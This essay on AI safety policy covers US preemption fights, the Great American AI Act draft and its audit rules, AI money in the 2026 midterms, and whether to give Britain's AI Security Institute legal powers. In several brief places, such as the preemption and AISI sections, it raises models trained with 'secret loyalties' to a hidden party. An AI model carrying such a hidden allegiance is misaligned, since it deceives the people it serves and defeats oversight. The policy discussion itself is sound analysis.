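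Governments' interest in AI safety rises and falls with events. Jess Whittlestone, who proposed government monitoring with Jack Clark in 2021, points to the change from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025, where the American vice president said he wasn't there to talk about safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone advises preparing policies in advance, because a serious incident or a striking new capability could suddenly revive interest.

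Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that Trahan wrote that the announcement led her to support a federal bill. The drawback is that laws written in response to a hacking scare will mostly address hacking.

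### Attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption means national law overrides state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The choice matters for frontier AI because California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws and Congress has not.

In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Bullock says this moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed.

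President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue states but can't repeal a state's law. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free enterprise, concluded that preempting state laws would still require a bipartisan compromise. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had already told Congress they would fight any blanket preemption.

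### The Great American AI Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered such a compromise in June 2026. Their Great American AI Act would have created federal rules for frontier developers in return for three years of preemption. It was a discussion draft, which means that they published it for comment before introducing a bill. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the main terms, in which CAISSI still has its old name, CAISI:

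| Subject | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Audits | Licensed private auditors check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day |
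| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| CAISI's budget | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| States | No laws specifically regulating AI development for three years |

The audits go well beyond Illinois's, which mainly compare a company's conduct with its own promises. Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete for customers by being lenient, with only the uncertain threat of lawsuits to discourage them from approving companies without proper scrutiny. The federal draft would let CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a bad auditor's licence. But it would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited, so the quality of audits would depend heavily on CAISI's willingness to revoke licences. Bullock also found it unclear whether a company would have to do anything if its auditor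 judged its safeguards inadequate.

The proposed $100 million is about ten times CAISI's regular budget and falls within the range that the Federation of American Scientists recommended. But it is only an authorisation, which permits spending but provides no money until Congress votes for it separately. A narrower bill to establish CAISI in law would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

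The draft does little about political risks, because it defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws. It does order a study of how the government pressures AI companies to limit what people can say, but it assigns the study to the commerce secretary, who serves the president.

Preemption could even remove some protection. The draft's definition of "development" includes "determining training or fine-tuning objectives", so a court might well find that the draft preempts a state law banning developers from training secret loyalties into their models. The state could presumably still forbid its own police from using such a model, because the draft preserves laws on how people use AI.

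The best protection in Trahan's proposal against a captured federal monitor is that state attorneys general could request all the non-public reports and help enforce the rules. Trahan's office argued in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

### Why safety groups disagreed about the bargain

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, rejected the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption.

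ARI warned that laws protecting artists, civil rights and children online were at stake (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). That warning is hard to reconcile with the draft, which preserves general laws on civil rights, copyright, privacy and child abuse material. Carson's concern about future laws is stronger. If a new danger arose from the way companies train models, states could not pass a law aimed at it for three years, and Congress might not act either.

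Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, liked the draft and argues in *The Flood* that its opponents had made two bets. They expected growing public concern to bring them a better deal later. They had also allied themselves with child-safety groups, trade unions and populists to defeat the 2025 moratorium, and most of these allies would never accept preemption in return for narrow safety rules. He considers both bets reasonable but damaging. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan in Massachusetts, including one that ended with a vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that other politicians will learn to avoid compromises on AI.

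Bullock took a position between the two. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. He would accept federal rules that replaced only the three state safety laws, but the draft would preempt any law "specifically regulating" AI development. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody can confidently predict how courts would read it. An amendment naming the laws to be replaced would have met his main objection, though probably not ARI's.

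In July Obernolte introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as co-sponsor (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and minimum federal requirements that states could build on.

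### The industry's objections

The case for one national rulebook is reasonable. Londono (2026) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, for the Cato Institute, that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". For frontier safety laws, the burden looks modest so far. Bullock notes that the three states' transparency rules are substantially identical, so a company that complies with one already meets most of the requirements of the others, apart from details such as reporting deadlines. The patchwork is more of a problem for AI law in general, since California alone enacted 24 AI-related laws in 2024 and 2025.

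The companies concerned should also be able to afford the direct cost of an audit. If five specialists spent a year on one at $300,000 each, it would cost $1.5 million, or 0.3% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500 million, plus the company's own staff time. Waiting for official approval before every release could cost a developer far more, but the Great American AI Act would not require approval.

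Small developers have a good argument against some laws. Trahan's office points out that a California law on training data, which the draft would override, applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. The argument is much weaker against the $500 million threshold used in both the draft and the three state safety laws, because it puts the heaviest duties on the companies best able to pay. The FRONTIER Act would also vary its duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under such thresholds, however, a small company could build a dangerous model and escape most of the checks.

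The draft lets companies remove trade secrets from published reports, but officials and auditors would still see a great deal of sensitive information. Sharing the unredacted reports with the states would make a cover-up harder but leaks more likely. If, for illustration, 50 attorneys general each had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% (1 − 0.99^50). To reduce this risk, attorneys general could read the most sensitive pages on a secure federal system without keeping copies.

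Companies that support regulation also try to limit it. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would restrict government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic has good reason to want limits on official power, since the government's export order forced it to withdraw two models in June. But under such a bill, the government might be unable to act against a model with a secret loyalty until its owner was about to use it.

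### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Most AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms came through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker, counts $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from industry groups and $44.4 million from groups favouring stronger rules. Either total is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

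The side that wanted more regulation spent more, in part because the companies that bear the costs were divided. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, which wants stronger safeguards. The money helps supporters of monitoring compete, but it also makes them depend on a company they want the government to monitor.

| Group | Main backers | Results in the general election |
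|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost three competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Four named Democrats won, four of five named Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

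In Gage's list of Public First's candidates, party predicts the result almost perfectly, which suggests that the Democratic wave mattered much more than the money. Gage gives the last two groups a record of "11 for 11", but that counts the Republican senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Only ten candidates lost, and nine of them were Republicans. The only loss the wave can't easily explain is that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

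The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The industry-backed group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Political spending can still influence politicians who never become targets. Leicht says that heavy spending has led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position on AI. The spending can also be hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), found that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

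### What the new Congress could pass

The midterms greatly improved the prospects for a monitoring law. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated that Democrats could end up with 261 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. On those estimates, and with everyone voting, Democrats would need this many Republicans:

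| Goal | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | None (218 votes needed) | 4 (60 votes needed) |
| Override a veto | 29 (290 votes needed) | 11 (67 votes needed) |

Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. If that happens, ARI will have been right to wait. He thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing, may replace the advisers he blames for the defeat, and will face less resistance from AI companies that want good relations with the new Congress. This is plausible but speculative.

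Democrats may not agree among themselves either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) points out that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus on AI.

A law that restrains the president's own use of AI would be much harder to pass than one that regulates companies, because he could veto it and perhaps few Republicans would want to defy him. Congress could attach limits on military AI to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump vetoed the defence bill in 2020, but Congress overrode him.

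Supporters would then have to protect the law after it passed. If Congress adopted the terms of the Great American AI Act, a later majority could extend preemption while cutting the testing unit's budget, leaving states unable to regulate AI development and the federal monitor without enough money to do so. To prevent this, the law could suspend preemption in any year the unit received less than its full $100 million.

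### Britain's institute without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded but has no legal powers. Developers voluntarily let it test models before release, and they benefit because it finds vulnerabilities they can fix. But they can withhold access, as they did for 17 days in September 2026.

A statute could set a deadline for access and penalties for missing it. It could also give AISI a right to see training records and models that a company uses only internally. AISI would need these to look for secret loyalties or exclusive access. Parliament can't easily force an American company to hand over a model that it doesn't offer in Britain, but it could make such access a condition of selling the company's other models there. When the White House asked developers to hold models back, a British legal duty would have given them a reason to refuse.

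Giving AISI legal powers might damage the cooperation it already gets from AI companies. Engineers who now discuss a model's weaknesses freely might send every answer through a lawyer if AISI could fine their employer. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting a separate regulator demand access and impose fines, and that regulator would ask AISI to do the testing. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

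Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later Britain has no such law, and ministers want an international agreement first. A British government with a Commons majority faces neither a presidential veto nor a 60-vote rule, so the delay is mostly its own choice. Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm, but Barker warns that Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

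Ministers created AISI and moved it to the Cabinet Office without an act of Parliament, and a later prime minister could close it in the same way. If a statute established AISI and protected its right to publish, ministers would have to ask Parliament to repeal the statute, though a determined majority could still do so.
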